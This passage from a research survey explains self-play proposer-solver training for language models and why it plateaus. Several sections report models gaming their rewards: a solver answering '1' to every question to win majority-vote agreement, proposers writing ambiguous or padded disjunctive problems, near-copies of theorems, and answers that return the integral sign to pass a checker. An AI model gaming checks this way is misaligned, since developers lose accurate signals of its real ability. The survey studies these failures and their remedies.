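| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 43.0% | 14.7% | 20.5% |
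| R-Zero | 39.5% | 46.3% | 20.3% | 29.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7% | 46.5% | 21.7% | 29.4% |
| Fixed proposer | 43.0% | 45.6% | 21.0% | 28.2% |
| SPICE | 44.9% | 48.7% | 25.2% | 32.4% |

SPICE has the best average for every model, but the exact margins may be unreliable. In 20 of the 44 individual results, its score matches that of another method or the untrained model to the decimal. Six of these ties are on AIME, where each score is an average over 32 runs, so coincidence is unlikely and the results may contain reporting errors. The order of the other methods is also uncertain. Absolute Zero scores higher than R-Zero on Qwen3-4B here, but lower in Huang and colleagues' own tests.

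A separate comparison supports the use of documents. With them, Qwen3-4B reached 43.9%, and without them it reached 40.7%.

### Why a proposer is not an opponent

In some ways a trained proposer behaves like an improving opponent. Liu and colleagues froze SPICE's solver at step 200 and gave it questions from later versions of the proposer. Its solve rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they froze the proposer instead, later solvers raised the rate from 55% to 85%, so both the proposer and the solver had improved.

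Unlike a Go player, a proposer is usually not rewarded whenever its opponent fails. If it were, the easiest way to win would be to set impossible problems. For example, it could set an abduction task that scrambles the input so thoroughly that nobody could work backwards from the output. The proposer would know an answer because it chose the input, but the solver would learn nothing by failing to find it. Absolute Zero therefore gives the proposer no reward for tasks the solver never solves. Go needs no such rule because a player can make the game harder for its opponent only by playing better, and the opponent needs to learn to answer better moves.

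The designer also has to choose which difficulty to reward, whereas self-play sets the difficulty automatically. The three methods differ in this choice. SPICE uses a bell-shaped function of the variance r̄(1 − r̄). For R-Zero, the first column is the share of answers that match the most common one.

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
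| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The choice of reward for the proposer affected the results. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with documents and changed only that reward, the model averaged 40.7% with Absolute Zero's formula, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with SPICE's. They tested only one model, but the result fits the earlier calculation that even odds give the largest updates.

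A solver can also succeed half the time on a problem because the result depends on chance, even though there is no skill to learn from it. For example, if a question has two reasonable readings, R-Zero's solver may split its answers evenly between them and earn the challenger the full reward. Absolute Zero excludes the most obvious cases by rejecting programs whose output changes from run to run.

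A proposer also needs a separate incentive to vary its questions. In a game, new moves lead to new positions, but a proposer can keep earning rewards with versions of the same good question. When Huang and colleagues removed the repetition penalty from R-Zero, its average mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 45.8%.

Training is also not guaranteed to settle at a useful point. A two-player zero-sum game has an optimal strategy for each side, even if self-play fails to find it. R-Zero rewards the challenger most when the solver is right half the time, but rewards the solver for being right every time, so their goals only partly conflict. The argument about Alice and Bob doesn't apply here because it relies on an exact table of states and on Alice's ability to demonstrate each task. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* returns to a competitive game between two copies of a model. In practice,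 proposer-solver training often levels off or collapses after a few rounds.

The two roles remain asymmetrical even when they share one set of parameters, unlike black and white in Go. Huang and colleagues tried R-Zero with a single model in both roles. The single model's average mathematics score peaked at 47.3%, compared with 49.1% for separate copies, and its majority answers were less accurate from the start.

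### What "zero data" means

Researchers have extended proposer-solver training to other tasks, usually calling it "zero data". *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models that search for information, and *Agent0* trains models that use tools. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that draws the pictures for visual questions. *LongZero* (2026) trains models to reason over long texts.

In these methods, "zero data" means that nobody supplies a set of problems for the reinforcement learning. The starting model has already learned from human writing. In an online discussion of *Absolute Zero*, one reader pointed out that Qwen 2.5 had trained on 18 trillion tokens. That text includes programs, textbooks and contest problems, so the model already has a good idea of what problems look like and how people solve them.

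R-Zero's instructions rely directly on this knowledge. They tell the challenger that it is an expert writer of competition problems, list fields of mathematics to choose from, and request a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. A randomly initialised network could not follow them. The starting model also affects how much such methods help, as Llama's small gain from Absolute Zero shows. AlphaZero, which started from random parameters, is therefore a poor comparison.

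### Starting from random parameters

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to AlphaZero's starting point. It trains two randomly initialised networks, a generator and a learner, using no natural data for the updates. The generator writes programs for a *universal Turing machine*, a very simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Each program produces a string of bytes, and the learner is trained to predict the next byte. Every program the generator can write will run, so the generator needs no prior training in a programming language.

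The learner doesn't solve problems with right or wrong answers, so the generator can't aim for a solve rate of one half. Rewarding it for strings that are hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are the hardest of all. Its reward is instead

|g · P(θ_earlier − θ_now)|

Here g is the gradient for the new string, which gives the direction of parameter change that would most affect the learner's predictions of it. The difference θ_earlier − θ_now measures how the learner's parameters have changed since the halfway point of training so far, and P rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does. The reward is large when learning the new string would change the parameters substantially and in a direction similar to their recent changes. It is small for a string the learner has mastered, which would barely change the parameters, and for random bytes, which would change them in unrelated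 directions.

The generator soon found programs with recognisable mathematical structure. It had found programs that produce geometric sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27 by round 256, and programs that produce Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Cowsik and colleagues found neither kind when they drew 164 million programs at random, with shorter ones more likely.

They then tested the learner on natural data it had never trained on, including text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA. Its prediction error L fell steadily with the compute C spent on self-play, following

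L = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is a floor that more self-play can't lower. A learner trained on randomly drawn programs improved much more slowly. One trained on strings from hand-designed grammars did better on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. The self-play learner could also pick up simple tasks from examples in its input. Given enough examples, it reversed strings almost perfectly, and it learned to add numbers.

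For text, α was 0.12, compared with published values of 0.05 to 0.10 for models trained on natural text. The exponent describes how quickly the error approaches its floor, so a higher value doesn't mean that self-play teaches language better. The floor is higher for a model that has never seen a word, because running programs can't reveal what a word means or when an event took place. Cowsik and colleagues therefore see self-play as an addition to natural data. When they continued training on real sound recordings, the self-play model needed 320 million tokens to finish learning, compared with 496 million from a random start. For images, it needed 421 million instead of 588 million. These figures exclude the compute used for self-play, which a developer could spread over several later models.

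The learner never trained on natural data, but Cowsik and colleagues used its error on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than 1% as many as those trained with Absolute Zero, and none was tested on the kind of mathematical problems used in verifiable-reward training. The experiment is good evidence that a self-made curriculum can teach general patterns from scratch, but the proposers that have improved mathematical reasoning in Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE all drew on human-written text from the start.

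## Why self-set problems stop helping

Proposer-solver training usually improves a model for a few rounds, after which its performance stalls or declines. With R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose to 49.1% by the third round and fell to 46.5% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues tested models of several sizes, and the scores of all of them eventually declined. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round.

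Researchers have blamed the plateau on wrong reference answers, faulty tasks, and rounds of problems with nothing new to learn. Some also argue on theoretical grounds that a model training on its own output can never gain information, which would make a plateau unavoidable.

### Wrong reference answers

R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and that answer becomes less reliable as the problems get harder. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the ground truth. The first-round solver got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. Over the same rounds, the share of the solver's most common answers that were correct fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. *AERO* (2026) reports a steeper fall with a different model, to 35% by the fifth round.

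Wrong reference answers probably do harm, but their number alone does not explain when R-Zero's models declined. In a second check, with Gemini as the judge, 53% of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's reference answers were correct in the second round, when its scores were already falling. The 4-billion-parameter model's scores were still rising in the third round, even though only 49% of its reference answers were correct. Huang and colleagues therefore suspect a broader problem, in which a model trained only on its own output loses variety or amplifies its biases.

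Reference answers can also improve during training. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labels problems from an existing collection, and its labels become more accurate each round. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, ran the same method on two small mathematics models. By the third round, the smaller model's average score rose from 37.1% to 40.3% and the larger one's from 45.3% to 50.6%, but further rounds added little or lowered the scores.

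A more severe failure occurs when the model learns to give consistent answers rather than correct ones. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model human-written problems without their answers. The model attempted each problem 32 times and earned a reward for every attempt that matched its most common answer. On MATH and old AIME problems, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO's 17,000 problems, it also did as well at first, but after 400 to 600 steps the model's test accuracy collapsed, while training on the true answers kept improving it.

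The reward rose sharply at the moment of collapse. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. A model that answers "1" to every question gets the maximum reward on every problem because its attempts always agree. Once all 32 attempts agree, every advantage is zero, and the rewards can no longer correct the mistake.

Repeated problems can't explain the collapse on DAPO, because at 16 problems per step the model had seen at most about 9,600 problems, little more than half the set. There was also no proposer, so the reward alone was enough to cause the failure. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to detect the peak, which preserves the gains but does not extend them.

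### Faulty tasks

Absolute Zero runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives different outputs. *Survive or Collapse* separates the effect of this filter, or *data gate*, from the effect of the reward. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs as the proposer and predicted their outputs as the solver. The solver earned reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

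The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations, in which every valid program returns one whole number. The table gives final accuracy. The untrained model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the tiny-language task.

| Gate | Proposer's standard | Solver's standard | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | true output | true output | 71% | 61% |
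| On | true output | agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | claimed output | agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | true output | true output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | claimed output | true output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | true output | agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | claimed output | agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

The model learned under every combination of rewards when the gate was on, even when neither reward used the true output. With the gate off, every Python run ended near zero.

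Rewarding true outputs did not prevent this, because the proposer began to write programs with no single true output. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order each time, so a solver that understands the program perfectly can still fail to match the recorded order. The tiny language rules out such programs, and solvers rewarded for true outputs in that language stayed close to their starting level without the gate. No reward was enough on its own in Python, but in the tiny language rewarding true outputs at least prevented collapse.

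Solvers rewarded for agreement failed differently. In Python, within about 200 steps, their attempts agreed almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. This happened sooner when the proposer's reward used the true output. *Survive or Collapse* attributes the faster failure to the clean, well-structured programs such a proposer writes, on which the solver can most easily learn to give a uniform answer. The solver is rewarded for that answer whether or not it is right.

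This explanation is uncertain. It is hard to reconcile with the same work's description of agreement as easiest on ambiguous tasks. In the tiny language, the run with the truthful proposer also ended with higher accuracy, 38% against 18%, but this does not show which run declined first.

The researchers then let a fraction of the rejected programs through, with both rewards independent of the true output. With 5% let through, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test programs barely changed. As the fraction rose from 20% to 40%, test accuracy fell from 65% to 0.4%. A broader average that included other tasks still looked normal at 40%, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

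Another run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then let 5% through. It reached 48% by step 500, compared with 69% for a run that kept the strict gate. But the run with a 5% leak from the beginning finished at about 67%. Either late errors do more damage than early ones, or results vary considerably between runs.

A strict gate may also be insufficient for other tasks. It removes tasks without a right answer, but it does not train the solver to answer the remaining ones correctly. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed on DAPO's problems when it was rewarded for agreement, even though those problems have definite answers.

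Correct tasks kept the model from collapsing, but even the stable runs stopped improving. With a strict gate and true outputs for both rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stagnated after about step 440. Late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and most of the others were excluded because they were no longer at a useful difficulty.

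### Rounds with nothing new to learn

To test whether a loop is running out of things to teach, researchers need a measure of what a set of problems contains. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose one for learners with limited computing power. For data X, consider every program P that can predict X within a set time, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

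The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. *Epiplexity* is the length of the best program, so it measures how much structure the learner can find. The repeating sequience 010101… has low epiplexity because a short program predicts it completely. Random bits also have low epiplexity because a longer program would predict them no better. Data with rich patterns have high epiplexity. Researchers can estimate epiplexity from how far a neural network's prediction error falls during training.

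Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, measured epiplexity over nine rounds of Absolute Zero with a 3-billion-parameter model. On tasks that ask for a program's input, the solver's average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. The epiplexity of these tasks was about 49,000 bits in the first round, 183,000 in the eighth and 49,000 again in the ninth. On tasks that ask for the program itself, epiplexity swung between roughly 76,000 and 460,000 bits.

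A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that the model is learning more from the problems. But the jumps may come partly from how epiplexity is measured. The procedure measures it after whichever pass through the data gives the shortest total description, so a shift from one pass to another can change the result sharply even if the tasks have hardly changed. Liu and colleagues also caution that epiplexity is not yet widely validated and that not all learnable structure helps a model solve problems.

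Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler measure, *learnable information gain*. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's problems and solutions. They then measure how badly it predicts the next round's text compared with the text it trained on:

C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_(t−1))

Here D_t is the text from round t, and ℓ is the small model's average prediction error per token after training on round t − 1. If the small model matched the earlier text exactly, C_t would equal the difference between the two rounds' distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) plus the change in entropy, or unpredictability. A value near zero usually means the new round resembles the old one.

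In a 15-round run based on R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. The table shows the later results on 500 problems kept out of training, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

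In ordinary verifiable-reward training, a model can lose variety while its accuracy on a single attempt holds steady, but in this run both fell. Wang and colleagues say the run checked answers against the true answers instead of a majority vote. If so, wrong reference answers can't explain its decline.

Across six self-training methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. The best possible stopping points would have added 0.8 percentage points.

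The measure is a useful warning, but "learnable" is too strong a word for it. Random text would score a large gain while teaching nothing, because it would be very hard for the small model to predict. The timing also does not prove that a lack of novelty causes the decline.

Experiments that add new problems give more direct evidence. After the rule stopped a run, Wang and colleagues continued training on questions from public mathematics collections, with the model still producing the solutions itself. This raised its average on seven benchmarks from 53.6% to 55.7%. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model trained on a fixed pool of geospatial questions improved from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds but was levelling off. When the researchers kept enlarging the pool, the model continued to improve. In both cases new questions helped even without human-written answers, so part of the plateau came from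 the limited range of questions.

### Can a closed loop add information?

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a closed loop cannot add information about what it is trying to learn. Let X be the target ability, and let P_t be the model's parameters after round t, both treated as random variables. The *mutual information* I(P_t; X) measures how much knowing the parameters reduces uncertainty about X. The proof has three premises:

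1. The problems and answers in a round depend only on P_t and on chance events unrelated to X.
2. The next parameters, P_(t+1), depend only on P_t, those problems and answers, and more unrelated chance.
3. Processing a variable cannot increase its mutual information with another variable. This is a standard theorem, the *data processing inequality*.

It follows that

I(P_(t+1); X) ≤ I(P_t; X)

so each round can preserve the information in the model or lose some of it, but never add any. The proof is valid, but data from outside or a verifier that knows the truth would break the first premise. It therefore applies most naturally to methods such as R-Zero, in which the solver's own votes decide what is correct.

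AlphaZero is a good test of what the proof implies because it needed only the rules and computation. The rules could count as an outside source, since they determine who won each game, but then the first premise fails and the proof does not apply. They could instead count as part of the loop, since they are a short program fixed in advance. But the rules also determine the best move in every position, so training has no uncertainty about X to reduce. The mutual information is then zero both before and after training, even though the program went from playing at random to beating Stockfish.

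The second reading is odd because Shannon's theory, which defines these quantities, doesn't account for the work needed to reach a conclusion. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so in Shannon's sense someone who knows the number learns nothing from being told the factors, but someone who can't easily factor it does learn something useful. Finzi and colleagues make the same distinction for AlphaZero. For a learner that can't do the computation itself, a description of the algorithm is very different from the network the algorithm produces after thousands of hours of computation.

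The researchers demonstrate the difference with *cellular automata*, rows of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30, because its output looked random to them. On rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computing power, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally simple and take equal work to run, but only rule 54 produced many learnable patterns.

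Computation can therefore give a limited learner something new to learn, but it does not always do so. Liu and colleagues argue that proposer-solver training can exploit problems that are easy to set and check but hard to solve. For instance, a proposer can multiply two primes and set the problem of factoring the product. It already has the factors, even if it could not have found them from the product. If the primes are too large, the problem is as useless to the solver as rule 30.

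This reply to the proof works best for mathematics and programming, where answers follow from axioms or the rules of a language and a program can check them. It does not help a closed loop learn the diameter of the Moon, which cannot be derived from axioms. It also does not make a majority vote reliable. Ten attempts together can be more accurate than one, so computation can improve R-Zero's answers for a while, but a mistake that most attempts share becomes the reference answer.

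### Does Absolute Zero outgrow its starting model?

Absolute Zero's checker does not depend on the model, so the proof does not rule out continued progress. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested whether Absolute Zero's models go beyond the abilities of the models they started from. They compared 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions on programming and mathematics benchmarks.

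The proposer set harder problems over time, and the solver wrote longer answers to them. The trained models scored higher than the originals when given few attempts per problem and lower when given many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, with a smaller loss in the range of problems the models could solve than ordinary verifiable-reward training tends to cause.

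Variety, measured by the entropy of the model's word choices, still shrank during training, though more slowly in a 3-billion-parameter model whose proposer role was not trained. Chae and colleagues also changed the proposer's reward to peak at a solve rate of one half, as in R-Zero. This lowered final accuracy by 2%, whereas a similar change raised the average by 2.9 points in SPICE's experiments. Better-matched difficulty therefore does not reliably fix the plateau.

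Chae and colleagues argue that Absolute Zero can't escape the limits of its starting model, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce a solution that the model has no chance of producing. This strictly rules out few solutions, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but in practice a solution with a one-in-a-trillion chance will never turn up in training.

That practical limit can move. Ordinary training on MATH taught one model to solve some problems it had previously failed in 256 attempts. Practice on easier problems can make a rare method common enough to appear in the model's attempts and earn a reward, provided that a person or the proposer supplies problems that build toward that method. Absolute Zero rewards its proposer for difficulty alone, so the reward does not specifically favor such problems.

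## Aiming generated problems at unsolved targets

A proposer rewarded only for difficulty can end up generating hard problems that don't help the solver learn to solve others. One remedy is to give the proposer a *target*, a problem the solver can't yet solve, and ask for easier problems that would help the solver solve it. Most experiments of this kind use formal mathematics, where a program can check a solution even to a problem that nobody has solved.

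### Proofs need no answer key

DeepSeek left proofs out of its training problems, but formal languages such as Lean make them easy to check. A person or a model writes both the statement and its proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. If a proposer writes that n − 1 divides n^k − 1 whenever n is at least 2, the solver submits a proof and Lean accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to supply a reference answer.

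For self-set problems, this is safer than taking a majority vote or running a program on a few test cases. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2026), which trains a model on programming tasks with formal proofs of correctness, describes rewards based on such tests as brittle and prone to spreading errors.

The lack of a Lean proof doesn't show whether a statement is false or just difficult, although a solver can sometimes settle this by proving its negation. Any statement with contradictory premises can be proved in Lean, since anything follows from a contradiction. Nor does Lean determine which statements are worth proving. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, see this as the main difference from board games. The rules of Go fix both the starting position and the winner, whereas the rules of a formal system determine only whether a proof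 is correct.

### Starting from axioms or proved theorems

Poesia and colleagues' system, Minimo, starts with a randomly initialised language model and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. The model both proposes statements, which these papers call conjectures, and guides the search for their proofs. As the model writes a statement, the program lets it choose only symbols that can keep the statement well-formed, so even an untrained model writes well-formed mathematics.

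At first, Minimo proves only 10 to 20% of its conjectures, but it learns from the failures by relabelling them. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and training then treats those steps as a proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Without relabelling, the proposer ended up writing only easy conjectures.

Over five rounds of 200 conjectures, the average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5. Minimo also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game about natural numbers, none of which it had trained on. But its conjectures mostly became harder by becoming longer. The conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the group's identity element. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a growing library of theorems. Minimo starts every proof from the axioms, so it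 can't build on its earlier theorems as mathematicians do.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) starts with a model that can already write Lean. The proposer is given a theorem the solver has proved, its proof, and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The solver tries to prove the statement 32 times. The proposer then trains on statements that the solver proved in no more than a quarter of its attempts, with proofs that use the lemma. To discourage needless complication, a filter removes the 20% of these statements whose proofs are shortest relative to the length of the statement. *STP* also gives more weight to statements that resemble the theorems still unproved.

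One seed theorem was that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The proposer generalised it to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ, which is harder but can be proved by a similar method. The proposer also conjectured that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, which is true but weak, because the remainder is always 0.

STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements, compared with an earlier best of 13.2%. The earlier result came from a different model, which may explain part of the difference. A test in Isabelle, another formal language, shows more directly why the conjectures help. At one stage of training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, which left almost nothing to learn from. The solver proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures.

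Many of the remaining statements can't be proved. Dong and Ma checked 20 by hand and found 13 unprovable, for instance because the original problem left out an assumption before it was translated into Lean. They estimate that even a perfect prover would reach only 39% to 69%. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) points out another weakness, that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the seeds are varied.

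### Self-Guided Self-Play

STP builds on what the solver can already prove. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) introduce Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), which instead starts from problems the solver can't solve. SGS uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for Lean: a solver, a proposer, and a *guide* that scores the proposer's work.

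The targets come from a large collection of problems translated into Lean by a program. Bailey and colleagues removed problems that existing provers often solved and those that a prover could disprove. They drew 5,000 of the rest at random and used GPT-5 mini to filter out those it classified as impossible, which left 3,323.

In each round, the proposer reads every target the solver has never proved and writes one simpler statement that should help with it. The solver then attempts each target and each new statement eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver trains on its correct proofs, except those of problems it solved more than half the time. The proposer's reward is a product:

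reward = difficulty term × guide score

If s is the solve rate on the new statement, the difficulty term is 1 − s. It is zero if the solver never succeeded, or if s was among the highest 30% in that round. The guide rates the statement's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if it has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. Its score is

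relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. The following invented cases show how the parts combine, assuming that no solve rate is in the top 30%.

| New statement | Solved | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful lemma | 2 of 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Tidy but unrelated theorem | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.00 |
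| Related but tangled statement | 1 of 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the target | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A generated problem that copies an unsolved target receives no reward as long as the solver keeps failing at it. An unrelated theorem can still receive more than half the reward of a useful one, so the score penalizes untidy problems more heavily than irrelevant ones.

The main run produced over 6 billion tokens and went through the targets more than 230 times. Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of targets the solver had proved at least once and fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used. The SGS curve flattens out at an asymptote of 67.1%. They report that this is 7% higher than the asymptote of the best version of reinforcement learning on the targets alone, and SGS passed that method's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds.

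After 200 rounds, the model had also solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. But by then the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. Long practice on a particular set of problems can let a model solve more of them than a model nearly 100 times larger, but it doesn't make the two equally good at proving theorems in general.

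Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the targets, and SGS eventually solved almost 10% of these. Some of that gain may be due to chance and to SGS's run being about twice as long, and another run of the ordinary method would probably have solved a few of them too. The new statements may also have helped, since among the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the proposer supplied usable practice problems more often as the solution approached. But a solver that is getting better at some area of mathematics would find both the practice problems and the target easier, so this doesn't prove that the practice problems led to the solutions.

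### What the parts of SGS contribute

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Progress on the targets | What happened to the new statements |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | best | stayed about as simple as the targets |
| No guide | slightly worse | became long and convoluted |
| Proposer not trained | worse again, but better than reinforcement learning alone | the solver soon mastered them |
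| No guide, and proposer not shown the targets | no better than reinforcement learning alone | were often difficult but did not help |

Without the guide, over 80% of the statements eventually had disjunctive conclusions, of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. A disjunction is true if any one of its parts is true, so a proposer can add irrelevant alternatives to a provable claim. The solver has to find the provable part, which makes the problem harder without teaching it much about the target.

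One target concerned the sides of a triangle, and a natural way to prove it is to treat each order of their lengths separately. Late in training, SGS generated a related problem that assumed one of these orders. For the same target, the version without the guide generated a convoluted set of alternatives.

The unguided proposer gave the solver more problems it could learn from, but the solver proved fewer targets. The fitted asymptote fell by only 1.6 points, from 67.1% to 65.5%, and refitting the main curve to random halves of its data moved the asymptote by about 1.1 points. The guide's effect on the quality of the statements is much clearer than its effect on the final result. Most of SGS's advantage over ordinary training seems to come from showing the proposer the targets, since the unguided version lost all of that advantage when its proposer could no longer see them.

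When the proposer was not trained, the number of useful new statements fell steadily as the solver learned to prove them. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that tries to solve its hardest problems by generating millions of variants of each and training on them.

The solver's training method also mattered. When the solver was trained with CISPO, a group-relative method, its attempts at each problem soon became almost identical, so they nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed. The proposer receives no reward in either case, and SGS did no better than CISPO alone.

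*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure a problem's usefulness directly. Let g be the gradient of the solver's error on a correct solution to the new problem, and let g_ref be the same for some reference problems that represent the goal. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

g · g_ref / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

The reward is close to 1 if practising on the new problem would change the solver in the same way as practising on the reference problems. In a test with Absolute Zero's programming tasks, the reference was 32 problems from MATH. With this reward, the model averaged 50.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.7% under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward and 48.0% when the proposer had no reward. Results varied by several points between runs, but there was no sign that rewarding difficulty helped with mathematics.

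*CompassPlay* also used the 3,323 Lean targets. The proposer was given a theorem the solver had proved, and that theorem's proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The revised method proved as many targets as a difficulty reward did in 150 rounds and used 40% fewer GPU-hours, though each method was run only once.

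### Easier integrals

Targets can be integrals as well as theorems. In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), the model writes easier variants of each integral, then easier variants of those, and trains on the variants. A program can check the model's answers by comparing them with a numerical calculation at five random points. Early models passed this check by returning the integral sign, so the researchers had to block such answers.

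Simonds and Yoshiyama generated about 5,000 variants from 10 integrals. Training on these variants raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on 100 other integrals from 1% to 82%. The starting score was so low because they had chosen integrals that GPT-4o could solve and this model couldn't. Training on the 10 original integrals alone never raised the score above 3%, and it fell to zero within 30 steps.

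LADDER's variants are not always easier than the original problem. In one example, the original integrand is (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) and its "easier" variant is x²/(x⁴ + 1). The original simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), a textbook integral, while the variant takes considerably more work. LADDER also generates all its variants before training begins, so their difficulty doesn't adjust as the model improves. The method still works because the model learns from whichever variants it sometimes solves.

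Training on variants of past exam papers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals. The researchers then generated about 800 variants of each question the model still got wrong and trained it on those, which raised the score to 90%. This is the most direct way to target unsolved problems, but the second gain was three or four questions out of 20, and a question counted as solved if the model answered it correctly at any point in the extra training.

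### Partial credit on long tasks

Proving a lemma is progress towards a theorem, but a model that gets halfway through a long office task usually earns no reward. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer supply intermediate goals with each task. Like Alice in the earlier maze experiments, the proposer sets a task by doing it. It explores a simulated environment, announces a task and completes it, saving the environment's state at useful points. The solver sees only the task description. It earns a reward of 1 for finishing, and otherwise the fraction of saved checkpoints it reached.

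Checkpoints let the solver learn even when every attempt fails, as long as some attempts get further than others. Suppose all eight rollouts fail and each is equally likely to reach one checkpoint or two. The chance that all eight get the same score, leaving the solver nothing to learn from, is 2 × (½)⁸, or about 0.8%.

The table shows success rates in a text-based household (ALFWorld), a set of science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a collection of simulated apps (AppWorld). The models had 4 billion parameters for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and 30 billion for AppWorld.

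| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |
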